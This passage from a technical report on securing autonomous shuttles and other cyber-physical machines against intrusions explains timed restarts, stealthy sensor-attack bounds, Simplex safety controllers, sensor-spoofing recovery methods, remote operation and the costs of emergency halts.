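2. Reach(*Y*, SC, ≤ *T*ₐ) ⊆ *S*. The machine also stays safe while the safety controller steadies it.
3. Reach(*Y*, SC, = *T*ₐ) ⊆ *R*. By the end of that time, the machine is in a state from which the safety controller can keep it safe indefinitely.

The reboot counts as time under attack because the actuators keep following the last command they received, which may have come from the attacker. In the theorem, *R* is a region engineers have already proved recoverable. The machine may be outside *R* when the reboot ends, as long as the safety controller can return it to *R* without letting it leave *S*.

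Abdi and colleagues tried the design on a laboratory helicopter and a simulated warehouse. The helicopter was a bench model with two fans and a pivoting frame, and it counted as unsafe if the fans hit the surface below. Its longest safe interval between restarts was 1.23 seconds, when it was far from any unsafe position. The intervals were shorter when it was already descending, and at low heights the safety controller could no longer keep the fans from hitting the surface. The warehouse's temperature had to stay between 20 and 30°C. Because air and concrete warm up slowly, the interval there could be as long as 6,235 seconds, or about an hour and three-quarters.

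They also calculated availability, the share of time the main controller is running instead of rebooting or waiting in isolation. It averaged 64.3% for the helicopter, whose computer reboots in 0.39 seconds, and 99.9% for the warehouse, with an assumed reboot time of 10 seconds. Both averages give more weight to the states in which each system usually operates.

The shuttle would do worse than the helicopter. With the same 0.39-second reboot, its 0.71-second window would leave 0.32 seconds between restarts, so the main controller would run less than half the time, even before counting the isolated interval. Timed restarts suit slow processes, such as heating, much better than vehicles in traffic.

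In tests on the real helicopter, the researchers killed the main controller, fed it false sensor readings in software, and switched off the fans as soon as the isolated interval ended. The helicopter never hit the surface. But when the attack on the fans resumed after every restart, the helicopter spent almost all its time rebooting or recovering and made no progress along its path. An attacker who could break in repeatedly could therefore still stop it from doing its job.

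A restart removes the attacker's software but not the flaw that let the attacker in, so the attacker can break in again. To make the attack harder to repeat, the researchers changed the order in which the computer created and ran its tasks.

For machines too fast to meet the three conditions, Abdi and colleagues considered restarting at fixed intervals without a guarantee. This helps if most attacks need longer than one interval to cause damage. If an attacker had a 5% chance of causing damage in each interval, the chance of damage within 20 intervals would still be 64%. But in one of their models, an attack was likely to succeed either soon after start-up or much later. Each restart repeated the risky early period, so for a long stretch the total probability of damage was higher with restarts than without them.

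### What breaks the restart guarantee

The guarantee assumes that the sensors report the true state and that the actuators carry out the commands they receive. It still holds if an attacker falsifies readings inside the computer, because the next restart removes the malicious software. It can fail if the attacker jams GPS or disturbs a sensor with electromagnetic interference, because the false readings continue after the restart and are used to calculate the next restart time.

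Suppose false readings show the shuttle 1 metre from the parked cars when it is really 0.5 metres away. The calculated window is 0.71 seconds, but the true one is 0.5 seconds. A response that takes 0.55 seconds would seem fast enough but would come too late.

An attacker who falsifies sensor data may be able to push a system into a different state without causing any extra alarms. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) presents a method for bounding the states that can be reached this way while the detector's alarm rate stays exactly the same. The bound is an outer one, so it may include states that no such attack can reach. To allow for these attacks, an engineer would have to make sure that the safe window is long enough when it starts from the worst state within the bound.

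The design also assumes that the stored software contains nothing malicious, though it may contain flaws. If an attacker has altered the stored copy, each reboot reloads the malicious code, which then runs during the isolated interval and can set the timer so that the next restart comes too late. Read-only memory prevents changes during operation, but updating a fleet remotely requires a way to write to that memory, and anyone who can use it can defeat the protection.

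### How long a hidden attack can last

Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli (2022), in *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, calculated how long a system can stay safe while exposed to an attacker who avoids alarms. They assumed that the attacker knows how the system works and can alter every command and sensor reading. In the linear systems they studied, such an attacker can calculate the effect of the false commands and subtract it from the readings, so that the readings look exactly normal while the machine moves off course.

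The attacker still cannot push harder than the actuators allow. To avoid detection, the attacker must also keep the mismatch between readings and predictions small. The detector adds up the squared mismatches over a number of recent readings and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold gives the attacker more room to act unnoticed, while adding up more readings at the same threshold leaves less.

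Griffioen and colleagues then track a region that must contain the machine's state, apart from the effect of random noise, which they bound separately. After *k* steps, of which *n* were under attack, the size of the region is at most

max(1, *γ*ᵏ⁻ⁿ × *g*ⁿ)

where 1 is its normal size, *g* is the factor by which it can grow in each attacked step and *γ* is the factor by which it shrinks in each trusted step. For illustration, let *g* be 1.2 and *γ* be 0.8. Two attacked steps and two trusted ones multiply to 0.92, so the region returns to its normal size in every cycle. Eight attacked steps and two trusted ones multiply to 2.75, so the region keeps growing from cycle to cycle until it extends beyond the safe set.

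The paper's example is a simulation of four connected water tanks, with 2-second steps and a detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate. The tanks overflow if the water rises more than 30 centimetres above its normal level. A defence that left the system exposed for two steps out of every four was guaranteed to be at least 99% safe, but one that left it exposed for eight steps out of ten had no such guarantee.

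The bound is deliberately cautious, so the tanks would not necessarily overflow without a guarantee. They never overflowed in 1,000 simulated trials of 100 steps each, with the longest exposure the bound allows, but the trials don't show how much longer the tanks could have lasted.

If the attacker corrupts the control software, the result holds only when the detector and the program that estimates the system's state run in a protected part of the computer. Griffioen and colleagues also leave for future work attacks that raise an alarm only after a delay. An operator therefore needs this kind of bound for attacks that stay hidden and the time budget for attacks that the detector finds.

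### Comparing recovery designs

Restarting on a timer is one of several ways to take control back from an attacker. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) presents a common method for comparing six kinds of design. For each design, the method calculates how long the machine can spend under attack, how long it can spend restarting and how much trusted control it needs before the next attack.

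The method was applied to a simulated car that follows another and must keep a gap of at least 2 units. The table shows the results for four designs in steps of 0.1 seconds. The last column is the gap that the guarantee requires when an attack begins.

| Design | Steps under attack | Steps restarting or restoring | Steps of trusted control needed | Gap required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differently built controllers, one of which crashes when attacked and triggers recovery | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
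| Timed restart without a safety controller | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Timed restart followed by a safety controller | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.83 |
| Restart when the attack causes a crash | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.82 |

Oddly, the design without a safety controller tolerates the longest attack and requires the smallest gap. In this model, air and road resistance slow a car that receives no commands, so a long restart works like gentle braking. The ranking could be very different for another machine, such as a drone, which would fall if its motors received no commands.

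The guarantees also require the following car to be at least 0.1 units slower than the car ahead when the attack begins. Cars in steady traffic travel at about the same speed, so they would not meet this condition. The simulations began with both cars standing still, 3 units apart, and the attacker closed the gap by at most about 0.13 units. This is a less demanding test than fast traffic would be.

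A machine with several controllers can restart one while another is working. In *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection for Resiliency* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2024), the controllers take turns, so that a freshly restarted one is ready at every switch. If a restart takes *T*ᵣ seconds and there are *N* controllers, each works for *T*ᵣ ÷ (*N* − 1) seconds at a time. With a one-second restart, that is 0.33 seconds for four controllers and 0.1 seconds for 11. Adding controllers therefore gives an attacker less time to break into each one and use it.

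In one design, controllers take turns running the machine, and a detector sets the command to zero after an alarm until the next controller takes over. In a simulation of a simple control system, the detector reduced the effect of attacks when there were one or four controllers, but made little difference with 11. With 11, the turns were so short that switching provided most of the protection, even against attacks that the detector missed. A false alarm also does little harm, because the next switch comes within a fraction of a second.

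Fu and colleagues also consider controllers that a restart cannot clean, for example because an attacker has altered their stored software. The system can tolerate some of these, but the limit would be one controller in 11, based on the figures for their simple system.

Their guarantee is weaker than that of Abdi and colleagues because it bounds the system's deviations only on average and doesn't ensure that the system always stays in the safe set. A shuttle could meet it and still leave its lane. The number of controllers is also limited, because the system has to authenticate each one before using it. In their second example, a power generator, authentication takes 0.05 seconds and a restart takes 0.35 seconds. With eight controllers, each controller's turn would end as soon as its authentication finished.

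### Attacks on several parts at once

A shuttle has separate computers for steering, braking and drive, and an attacker may control more than one of them. Badr and Al Maruf (2025), in *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems*, extend the timing approach to such systems. They give each part *i* a criticality index *ρ*ᵢ, a negative number that shows how fast an attacker in control of that part could use up the safety margin. If part *i* recovers in time *t*ᵢ and the whole system starts with a margin *c*, it stays safe when

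*ρ*₁*t*₁ + *ρ*₂*t*₂ + … + *c* ≥ 0

This holds for attacks in any order and with any overlap, as long as each part is attacked only once before the whole system has recovered. The system then needs time to rebuild its margin before the next round of attacks.

An engineer who checks whether steering and braking each recover in time, allowing each the whole margin, could miss the danger of an attack on both. If an attack on the steering can use up 0.6 metres of a 1-metre margin and an attack on the brakes another 0.6 metres, each system passes its check, but the two attacks together can exceed the margin.

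Badr and Al Maruf tested the idea in a simulation of three connected rooms whose average temperature had to stay between 15 and 20°C. The safety margin was 5 units, and attacks on the three rooms could use up at most 1.80, 1.80 and 1.25 units, leaving at least 0.15. The system stayed safe when the attacks were simultaneous, consecutive or partly overlapping. When the researchers lengthened the recovery times by 25–40%, a simultaneous attack pushed the temperature out of range. The simulated rooms heat and cool far faster than real ones, so the recovery times of 9 to 101 milliseconds can't be applied to real buildings. The method covers only false commands to actuators, not attacks on sensors or communication links.

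### Permanent limits on speed and distance

The inequality also allows a system with a larger margin to recover more slowly. An operator can create that margin in advance by making the machine drive more slowly or keep further from obstacles at all times.

Suppose a queue of stationary cars is 45 metres ahead of a shuttle, and an attacker prevents it from braking. At 15 metres per second, the shuttle needs 37.5 metres to stop. That leaves 7.5 metres, or a safe window of 0.5 seconds, which is too short even for the 0.55-second response. Capping the speed at 10 metres per second increases the window to 2.8 seconds.

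Cutting the speed by a third makes the window more than five times as long because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Keeping a longer distance helps less. At 15 metres per second, another 5 metres of clear road would extend the window from 0.5 to 0.83 seconds, barely longer than the 0.81-second response.

Adding space at the sides helps even less, because the sideways window grows only with the square root of the margin. For the 0.81-second response to finish in time, the shuttle would need 1.31 metres on each side instead of 1 metre, which would rule out some narrow streets. A speed cap can also slow a sideways attack, because the same steering angle produces less than half as much sideways acceleration at 10 metres per second as at 15. If neither the attacker nor the safety controller could turn the wheels further at the lower speed, the window would grow from 0.71 to 1.06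 seconds. But a shuttle has to turn its wheels further at low speed to get around corners, and an attacker could use that extra steering angle too.

A cap in the main control software disappears as soon as the attacker controls that software, so separate hardware has to enforce it.

A speed cap makes trips longer. At 15 metres per second, 6 kilometres take 6 minutes 40 seconds, and at 10 metres per second they take 10 minutes. If the shuttles spent all their time at top speed, the operator would need 750 capped shuttles to do the work of 500 uncapped ones. Longer gaps between vehicles reduce the number a lane can carry. If every vehicle in a lane were 5 metres long and travelled at 15 metres per second, lengthening the gaps from 45 to 50 metres would reduce the flow from 1,080 vehicles an hour to about 980. On the fleet's illustrative figures, the operator would accept longer trips and longer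 gaps over 2.19 million hours of driving a year to reduce the harm from about two intrusions.

The operator could reduce the delay by applying the cap only where the safe window is short, such as beside cyclists or on narrow streets. If these places made up a tenth of the distance, trips would take 5% longer instead of 50%. The hardware that enforces the cap would then need the shuttle's location, and an attacker who can fake its GPS position could lift the cap where it is needed most.

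## Building fallback actions that work on a compromised machine

A fallback action is only as reliable as the parts that carry it out, and an attacker may already control some of them. If a shuttle pulls over using a false GPS position, it may drive onto a crowded pavement. Engineers therefore have to list every sensor, actuator, computer and communication link that an action uses, and work out what an attacker could do by controlling each one.

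### What each action has to trust

The table lists seven actions for the shuttles, from the mildest to the most disruptive.

| Action | Sensors | Actuators | Computers and links | If an attacker controls one of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse remote commands | As in normal driving | As in normal driving | The gateway that filters radio messages | An intruder already on board keeps control, and help from the control room no longer gets through |
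| Cap speed and widen gaps | Wheel speed, distance to the vehicle ahead | Drive, brakes | A limiter separate from the main computer | A speed reading that is too low lets the shuttle exceed the cap |
| Drop a suspect sensor | All the remaining sensors | As in normal driving | The program that identifies the bad sensor | The program may discard a good sensor and keep the false one |
| Hand over to the safety controller | The safety controller's own sensors | Steering, brakes, drive | The switch, the safety controller and their wiring | The switch may not operate, or the safety controller may act on false data |
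| Continue to a refuge | Location, obstacles, lane position | Steering, brakes, drive | Map, route planner, main or backup controller | The attacker may choose the destination or cause a crash on the way |
| Pull over | Lane position, obstacles beside and behind | Steering, brakes | Path planner | The shuttle may steer into a cyclist or off the road |
| Stop in lane | Lane position, traffic behind | Brakes, some steering | Brake and steering controllers | The shuttle may leave its lane or fail to stop |

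Stopping immediately is the most disruptive fallback, but it relies on the fewest parts of the shuttle. A shuttle that brakes at 3 metres per second squared from top speed stops in 5 seconds, and needs little more than working brakes and a way to stay in its lane. Driving to a refuge, such as a depot 600 metres away, takes two minutes at 5 metres per second and requires nearly every part to work throughout. If the shuttle had lost GPS and its wheel sensors were wrong by, say, 2%, it would misjudge its position by 12 metres on arrival. A refuge is therefore a good choice when the attack affects one known part, such as the radio link, but a poor one when nobody knows how far the intruder has got.

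No braking action works if the attacker controls the only brakes. Cutting power to the motor prevents further acceleration, but a shuttle that coasts from 15 metres per second and loses 0.2 metres per second every second would roll for about 560 metres. A separate parking brake that slowed it by 1.5 metres per second every second would reduce this to 75 metres. The shuttle needs a second brake of this kind that messages on the main network cannot release.

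### Machines that cannot simply stop

Other machines have similar mild actions, but a different end state.

| Machine | Milder actions | End state | Danger of simply stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with rotors | Refuse new destinations, slow down, drop a sensor | Hover briefly, then land at a checked site | It falls if the motors stop, and hovering drains the battery |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Hold height and heading | Circle in clear airspace, then land on a runway | It needs forward speed to stay in the air |
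| Ship | Reduce speed, steer from a separate local control | Hold position or anchor away from traffic | It takes a long time to stop, then drifts with wind and current |
| Robot arm | Slow down, keep further from people | Stop with mechanical brakes on its joints | It may drop its load or trap someone |
| Chemical reactor | Lock the settings, reduce the feed | Feed closed, cooling running | The reaction may go on producing heat |

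An emergency button that cuts all power to the reactor could stop the cooling pump and cause the accident the button is meant to prevent. The pump therefore needs its own power supply and a control circuit that the plant's network cannot switch off.

For ships, Brettin and colleagues describe a proposed "operational envelope", which sets operating limits that account for what human operators and fallbacks can do. If an attacker cuts a crewless ship's link to shore, the operators can no longer intervene, and the onboard fallbacks have to be enough on their own.

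### The Simplex architecture

Handing over to a safety controller can take control of the steering away from an attacker without ending the trip. A common design for this is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

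A sorting program illustrates the idea. It can try a fast but unproven method, check that the result contains the same items in the right order, and use a slow but proven method if the check fails. The final list is always correct, even if the fast method has mistakes.

A machine cannot take back a movement, so the check has to come before the harm. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) divides the design into three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantees, the safety controller, and a decision module that switches between them. In the notation used for scheduled restarts, the decision module leaves the main controller in charge only while

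Reach(*x*, UC, ≤ *δ*) ⊆ *R*

Here *δ* is the time until the safety controller could take effect if the module waited for its next check. The condition means that nothing the main controller does in that time can make the machine unrecoverable.

Suppose the module checks the shuttle every 0.1 seconds and switching takes 0.2 seconds, so *δ* is 0.3 seconds. An attacker starts steering the shuttle towards parked cars 1 metre away. The check at 0.4 seconds passes and the one at 0.5 seconds fails. The safety controller takes effect at 0.7 seconds, inside the safe window of 0.71 seconds, and stops the drift with 2 centimetres to spare.

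This response needs no intrusion alarm because the module reacts to the shuttle's position and speed, whatever the cause. But it can also interrupt normal driving. If the shuttle had to pass a parked car with less than 18 centimetres to spare, the check would fail even without an attack.

An intrusion alarm can be a second reason to switch. In *S3A* (2012), an early extension of Simplex to intrusions, a monitor measures how long the main controller's code takes to run and triggers the switch if the timing looks wrong. The decision module still watches the physical state when the timing looks normal.

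*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) combines Simplex with an attack detector for a robot arm near a human arm. The attacker replays old observations that make the robot appear to be getting safer while it is actually moving into danger. The robot makes a protective stop when the detector's confidence in an attack stays above 0.9 for a set period. Of 30 switches to this stop, 28 came after the attack had begun and two came before, so the rule sometimes stopped the robot unnecessarily.

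### Keeping the switch and the backup out of reach

An attacker who can alter the decision module can prevent it from switching to the safety controller, and one who can alter the safety controller can wait until it takes over. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put both components in a "safe domain", along with sensing and actuation. The neural network that normally drives the machine runs under Linux in a separate domain. Its commands have to pass through the safe domain to reach the motors, so the safe domain can disconnect it.

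Both domains share one chip, separated by a hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. Nesti and colleagues tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, and the fallback handled the neural network's unsafe behaviour. The tests didn't include an attack on the hypervisor, and a successful one would expose both domains. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of resilience methods, describes a design called BlueBox that runs the safety controller on isolated hardware instead.

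Separate hardware does not help if both computers share a design fault. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes this limit of ordinary redundancy, which is a reason to use different algorithms or kinds of sensor. The same message could also crash two identical controllers. BFT++, another design in the survey, sends each input to the backup after a short delay, so if the input crashes the main controller, the backup can discard it unprocessed and take over. This works only when the attack causes a crash, and an attacker who quietly takes control may not cause one.

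*CyFence* (2025) places the check on outgoing commands in a protected part of the processor. The check stores the controller's inputs and settings, tests whether its outputs fit the machine's expected physical behaviour, and triggers a prepared response if they don't. An intruder in the main controller cannot alter the check. However, it runs in every control cycle, so it must be fast, and simple enough for engineers to verify.

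Independent computers can still receive the same false readings. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulated safety filter, a program that overrides commands that would lead to danger. The attacker shifts the estimated state towards the middle of the safe set, so the filter does not intervene while the real state becomes unsafe. The system stayed safe when the filter allowed for the largest estimation error the attack could cause. However, a larger allowance makes the filter intervene further from danger.

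*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) compares monitors for a learned controller in a mobile-phone network, where the state must stay below 1. One monitor, which tracked every state consistent with the readings, kept the peak at 0.58 and switched to the fallback at step 13, while a more cautious monitor switched at step 5. But if the first monitor used the estimate from the start of its observation period without projecting it forward to the present, it lost control of the state by step 16. The paper concludes that such a design turns a safety failure into a loss of service, though the attacker still has some influence over the switch to the fallback.

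The shuttle's safety controller therefore needs at least its own wheel-speed sensor, a short-range obstacle sensor and direct wiring to the brakes. These only need to be good enough for slowing down and staying clear of nearby obstacles, not for driving across a city.

### Recovering from attacks on sensors

A machine with too few independent sensors has to work out which readings it can still use. Dash and colleagues built a system for this called DeLorean and presented it in July 2024. It keeps a rolling record of what the sensors reported before an alarm. When an alarm sounds, it takes these steps:

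1. It stops recording, so that false readings do not enter the record.
2. For each sensor, it checks whether the error between past and present states has exceeded its normal range. It looks at a sequence of four earlier steps, which helps to separate an attack from a brief disturbance.
3. It replaces the readings of the sensors it judges to be under attack with estimates from the record, and keeps using live readings from the rest.
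4. A recovery controller steers the vehicle with this mixture.

The record covers 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle, because a gradual GPS attack could go undetected for about that long.

The researchers tested DeLorean on two simulated vehicles and four real ones (three drones and a rover). They varied how many of five sensor types they attacked. The table compares DeLorean with the recovery method that ignores every sensor after an alarm.

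| Sensor types attacked | Ignoring every sensor: simulated missions completed | DeLorean: simulated missions completed | DeLorean: real missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 82% | 88% | 80–90% |
| 5 | 82% | 82% | 80% |

The real vehicles averaged 92.5%, and none crashed. In the simulations, 4% of missions ended in a crash when four or five sensor types were under attack. With all five under attack, DeLorean has no live readings to use, so it does the same as the other method.

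The diagnosis also prevented some responses to false alarms. In 20 simulated flights with a moderate wind, DeLorean started an unnecessary recovery on one flight, while other methods did so on three or four. The difference is encouraging but amounts to only two or three flights.

The team attacked the real vehicles by changing software to add errors to the sensor readings, not with radio signals or sound waves. They also assumed there were no obstacles and that nobody had attacked the vehicle's software or communication links. An intruder inside the autopilot could alter the record or switch off the diagnosis.

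*SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) tested DeLorean and four other methods on missions where the vehicle also had to obey rules, such as keeping away from obstacles, staying above a minimum height and not crossing a virtual boundary. DeLorean recovered in about 46% of the simulated missions. Obstacles mattered a great deal, as 81% of its failures ended in a collision.

SpecGuard, the researchers' own system, uses a neural network that learned by trial and error in simulation. Its reward rose the more fully it followed each rule, so it learned to correct its course before breaking one. The researchers then trained it against false sensor readings. They tested it as the vehicle's permanent controller and as a backup that takes over after an alarm, and the backup version recovered three times as fast.

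In 1,200 simulated missions with obvious attacks, SpecGuard recovered in 92.1% and broke at least one rule in 13.5%. The failures came from missing the target by more than the allowed 5 metres, and none involved a collision. With gradual attacks, it recovered in 90.4%. In 20 missions each on a real drone and a real rover, it recovered in 90% and 100% respectively, with no collisions. Forty missions are too few to rule out a true collision rate of up to about 7%.

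These results are for attacks on one sensor at a time. SpecGuard broke a rule in 24% of 600 simulated missions in which the researchers attacked GPS and the gyroscope together. It also has to run in a trusted part of the vehicle's computer, so it does not replace an isolated safety controller.

Later recovery methods make fewer assumptions about which sensors are sound. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues compare a version of their drone controller that ignores every sensor with one that ignores only the attacked sensor. The second performs slightly better and lands the drone in the middle of the target area, but only if the drone can identify the attacked sensor. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) instead limits a drone's commands so that the drone stays safe even if some readings are false. In tests on a real drone, the filter prevented the unsafe behaviour that a sensor attack otherwise caused.

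A group of drones can also share trustworthy information. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) studies false satellite signals that shift every drone by the same amount, so the distances between them still look right. In simulated flights, some drones had an independent position reference, and the others measured their distance from those drones. Position errors fell to 0.45 metres for drones with a reference and 0.56 metres for those without. A shuttle fleet could use fixed roadside beacons similarly, but the beacons would also need protection.

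### Stopping in the lane

Cars can use the lines on the road as an independent reference for their position. Some cars combine GPS with laser scans and motion sensors to estimate where they are, but false GPS signals can still push the combined estimate sideways, in some cases by 10 metres. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, October 2023) presented a defence against this called LD3, which uses a camera to detect the lines.

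LD3 compares the car's estimated distance from the centre of the lane with the distance the camera measures, and uses CUSUM to decide when the disagreement warrants an alarm. After an alarm, the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared along the centre of the lane. LD3 combines both estimates, giving less weight to whichever has recently deviated further from the centre, rather than relying on the camera alone, because an attacker could also place misleading markings on the road.

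The researchers rejected pulling over, because a car that cannot determine its exact position cannot plan a safe path to the roadside. They also rejected driving on until the system recovered, since this would give the attacker more time.

They first calculated how LD3 would respond to 562 attacks, using sensor recordings from real roads. It detected all of them without a false alarm. The car would have crossed a lane line in only four cases, and in all 562 it would have stopped inside its lane. When the same alarm triggered braking alone, with no correction to the position, more than 75% of attacks in one set of motorway recordings still pushed the car at least 1.9 metres sideways.

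LD3 also kept a simulated car in its lane in four driving scenarios. The team then tested it on a real vehicle at 2 and 4 metres per second in a parking lot with a marked lane, feeding the false positions directly into the software. When the vehicle stopped from the higher speed, its maximum deviation averaged 0.36 metres, and it came to rest within 0.1 metres of the centre. Without LD3, someone had to press the emergency button to keep the vehicle from hitting the kerb.

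The low speed of the parking-lot test made it easier. A vehicle braking at 4 metres per second squared stops from 4 metres per second in one second, but takes 3.75 seconds to stop from the shuttles' top speed. That gives a false position nearly four times as long to steer the vehicle off course. LD3 could also fail if someone attacked the position estimate and the lane detection together.

In March 2026, Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu (2026), in *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems*, proposed a simpler response for a car following another. An intrusion alarm overrides the cruise control and brakes at a fixed rate *a*. The alarm latches, so braking continues even if later readings look normal. Their proof that this prevents a collision starts from the distance that the car normally keeps:

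*hv* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

Here *v* is the car's speed and *h* is a reaction time, typically 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. If the alarm comes within *h* seconds, the car still has at least the second part of the distance left, which is enough to stop.

The proof assumes that the detector catches every dangerous speed reading and that the car does not speed up between the start of the attack and the alarm. The second assumption leaves out the acceleration that an attacker would want to cause. For example, with a 2-second reaction time and braking at 3.4 metres per second squared, a shuttle at top speed keeps 63 metres from the vehicle ahead. If an attacker accelerated the shuttle at 2 metres per second squared during the reaction time, it would need 87 metres to stop, so it would hit the vehicle ahead if that vehicle were stationary.

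The tests were all simulations. With a perfect detector, the car avoided a collision. With imperfect detectors, it lasted longer before crashing as accuracy rose, especially above about 95%. The attack is puzzling because it exaggerated the car's speed, which by the paper's own equations should make the cruise control slow the car down. The study is better evidence for the logic of the time budget than for how a real car would behave.

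### Stopping without reading the surroundings

An attacker cannot easily mislead an emergency stop that uses no outside sensors, but stopping may put the vehicle in more danger than driving on. Brettin and colleagues do not count such a stop as a minimal-risk manoeuvre. SAE J3016 lists stopping in lane as an example of a "failure mitigation strategy", which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal-risk condition.

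Braking harder can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a car is 20 metres behind a shuttle, both are travelling at 15 metres per second, and the car's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the shuttle brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the car stops about 16 metres behind it. If the shuttle brakes at 8, the car needs 41 metres to stop but has only 34, so it hits the shuttle. A sensor that measured only the distance and speed of the vehicle behind would be enough to choose the gentler stop.

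Shen and colleagues accept an in-lane stop because they expect the vehicle behind to keep a safe distance, and because leaving the lane would be much more dangerous. The two positions are compatible if the fallback has its own small set of sensors. The shuttle can use them to decide how hard to brake and to check whether the roadside is clear. If these sensors fail too, it can stop in its lane.

### What a remote operator can and cannot do

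Fleet companies often plan for a person in a control room to help a vehicle in difficulty. In remote assistance, the person gives the automated system advice, such as a path around an obstacle, and the system drives. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes.

Both depend on a radio link that neither the vehicle nor its maker fully controls. Suppose a remote operator takes over a shuttle because its software cannot handle a building site, and the link fails halfway through. Neither the operator nor the software can then drive it through the rest of the site. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose allowing remote driving only where a dedicated on-board system can complete a minimal-risk manoeuvre without the link. BSI Flex 1886, a British standard for remotely operated vehicles, also requires this on-board ability, and describes stopping in a straight line as "unlikely to be a low-risk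 manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

The international standard ISO 23793-1 instead treats the manoeuvre as a function of the main automated driving system. That may be adequate when the link fails by accident, but after an intrusion the main system may itself be compromised, so it is better to have a separate system perform the manoeuvre.

The shuttle should be able to stop without a remote operator. Companies can estimate from network data how often the operator's link drops out, but an attacker can jam it at the worst moment. An intruder in the vehicle's systems may also alter the video, so that the operator steers around an obstacle that does not exist. A remote operator can still help to judge a suspected intrusion and call for assistance.

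### Restarting after a suspected intrusion

Simplex designs normally return control to the main controller once the machine is stable. This makes sense after a brief software error, but after an intrusion it may give control back to the attacker, because a stable vehicle can still have malicious software on board. The safety controller should keep control, or keep the vehicle stationary, until someone has dealt with the suspected intrusion.

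The rules differ on who may end the stop. According to Kröger and Brettin, the European Union's regulation accepts confirmation from the vehicle's self-checks, an operator or both, while ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction. In Germany and Switzerland, a remote operator checks the vehicle's proposed manoeuvre for rejoining traffic. German rules also let the operator suggest another manoeuvre when the vehicle requests one. In Switzerland, only a driver on site may move the vehicle if the automated system cannot.

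A self-check is poor evidence after a suspected intrusion, because the compromised computer may be the one that runs it. For the shuttles, a security specialist should decide whether the software is trustworthy, and an operator should decide whether the vehicle can safely move. Together they would need to check:

1. **The software.** A separate device compares the stored software with the maker's copy, and the shuttle then reloads it.
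2. **The way in.** The specialist closes the route that the intruder used or disables the part it leads to, since a restart alone leaves the flaw in place.
3. **The sensors.** On a stationary shuttle, the wheel-speed sensors and gyroscope should read zero, and the GPS position should match a known landmark. A jammer may still be nearby.
4. **The brakes and steering.** The safety controller tests them at walking pace in a clear space.
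5. **The other shuttles.** The same alarm elsewhere may mean that the attack is still going on.
6. **The passengers and the road.** The operator checks the people on board and the traffic around the shuttle.

After a false alarm there is no intruder to find, so the specialist can only report that these checks found nothing. The fleet's operator needs to decide in advance how much checking is enough, or the shuttles could stay parked indefinitely.

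Moving off is also dangerous. Kröger and Brettin point out that the connection may fail during the move, a faulty vehicle may swerve into a worse position, and other drivers may not expect a parked vehicle to start moving. Waiting is risky too, since traffic can change around a vehicle that stopped in a reasonable place. On a motorway, they see a strong case for moving a vehicle out of a traffic lane quickly, but a vehicle on the hard shoulder may do better to stay there even if it can drive.

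Kröger and Brettin based their analysis on discussions among up to eight knowledgeable participants, who traced what could follow from five causes of a stop, including loss of power and loss of data transmission. The analysis includes no measured risks, but it shows that an operator may have to choose between leaving a vehicle in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk. They suggest that a vehicle should perhaps not drive in places where its fallback could end this way, even if it can normally drive there safely.

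They considered private cars, but a fleet also needs enough room to stop. If an attack made 50 shuttles pull over on the same few streets, they might not all fit at the roadside. The operator would have to plan stopping places for the whole fleet and a way to tow vehicles whose software can't yet be trusted.

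## What an unnecessary halt costs

An operator deciding whether an alarm justifies a halt has to know how much harm the halt could do. A shuttle that stops in an empty lay-by because of a false alarm makes a few passengers late. The same stop in the middle lane of a fast road could cause a crash, and 50 such stops at once could keep ambulances from reaching patients. The best evidence of this harm comes from driverless taxis that stopped because of power cuts, bad weather or technical faults. These stops were not responses to intrusion alarms, so they can't be used to judge how well detectors work.

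### Adding up the cost

The cost of a halt has seven main parts.

| Cost | How to estimate it | Where it is highest | Effect of many halts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions from behind | Vehicles that arrive during the halt × chance that each hits the machine × harm per crash | Fast roads, bends, unlit streets | Drivers meet several obstacles on one trip |
| Stranded passengers | People on board × waiting time, plus the risk of walking through traffic | Elevated roads, tunnels | Help takes longer to reach each vehicle |
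| Blocked emergency services | Emergency journeys an hour × hours blocked × harm per delay | Narrow streets, fire stations, hospital entrances | Detours may be blocked too |
| Traffic delay | Vehicles in the queue × time each one waits | Busy roads with no room to pass | Queues run into each other |
| Lost service | Cancelled trips × extra cost or risk of the alternative | Areas with few other ways to travel | No spare vehicles fill the gap |
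| Recovery work | Staff time, towing and software checks | Places that a tow truck cannot easily reach | Recovery crews run out |
| Lost trust | Chance of a suspension × the service it would stop | Busy public places | A regulator may stop the whole fleet |

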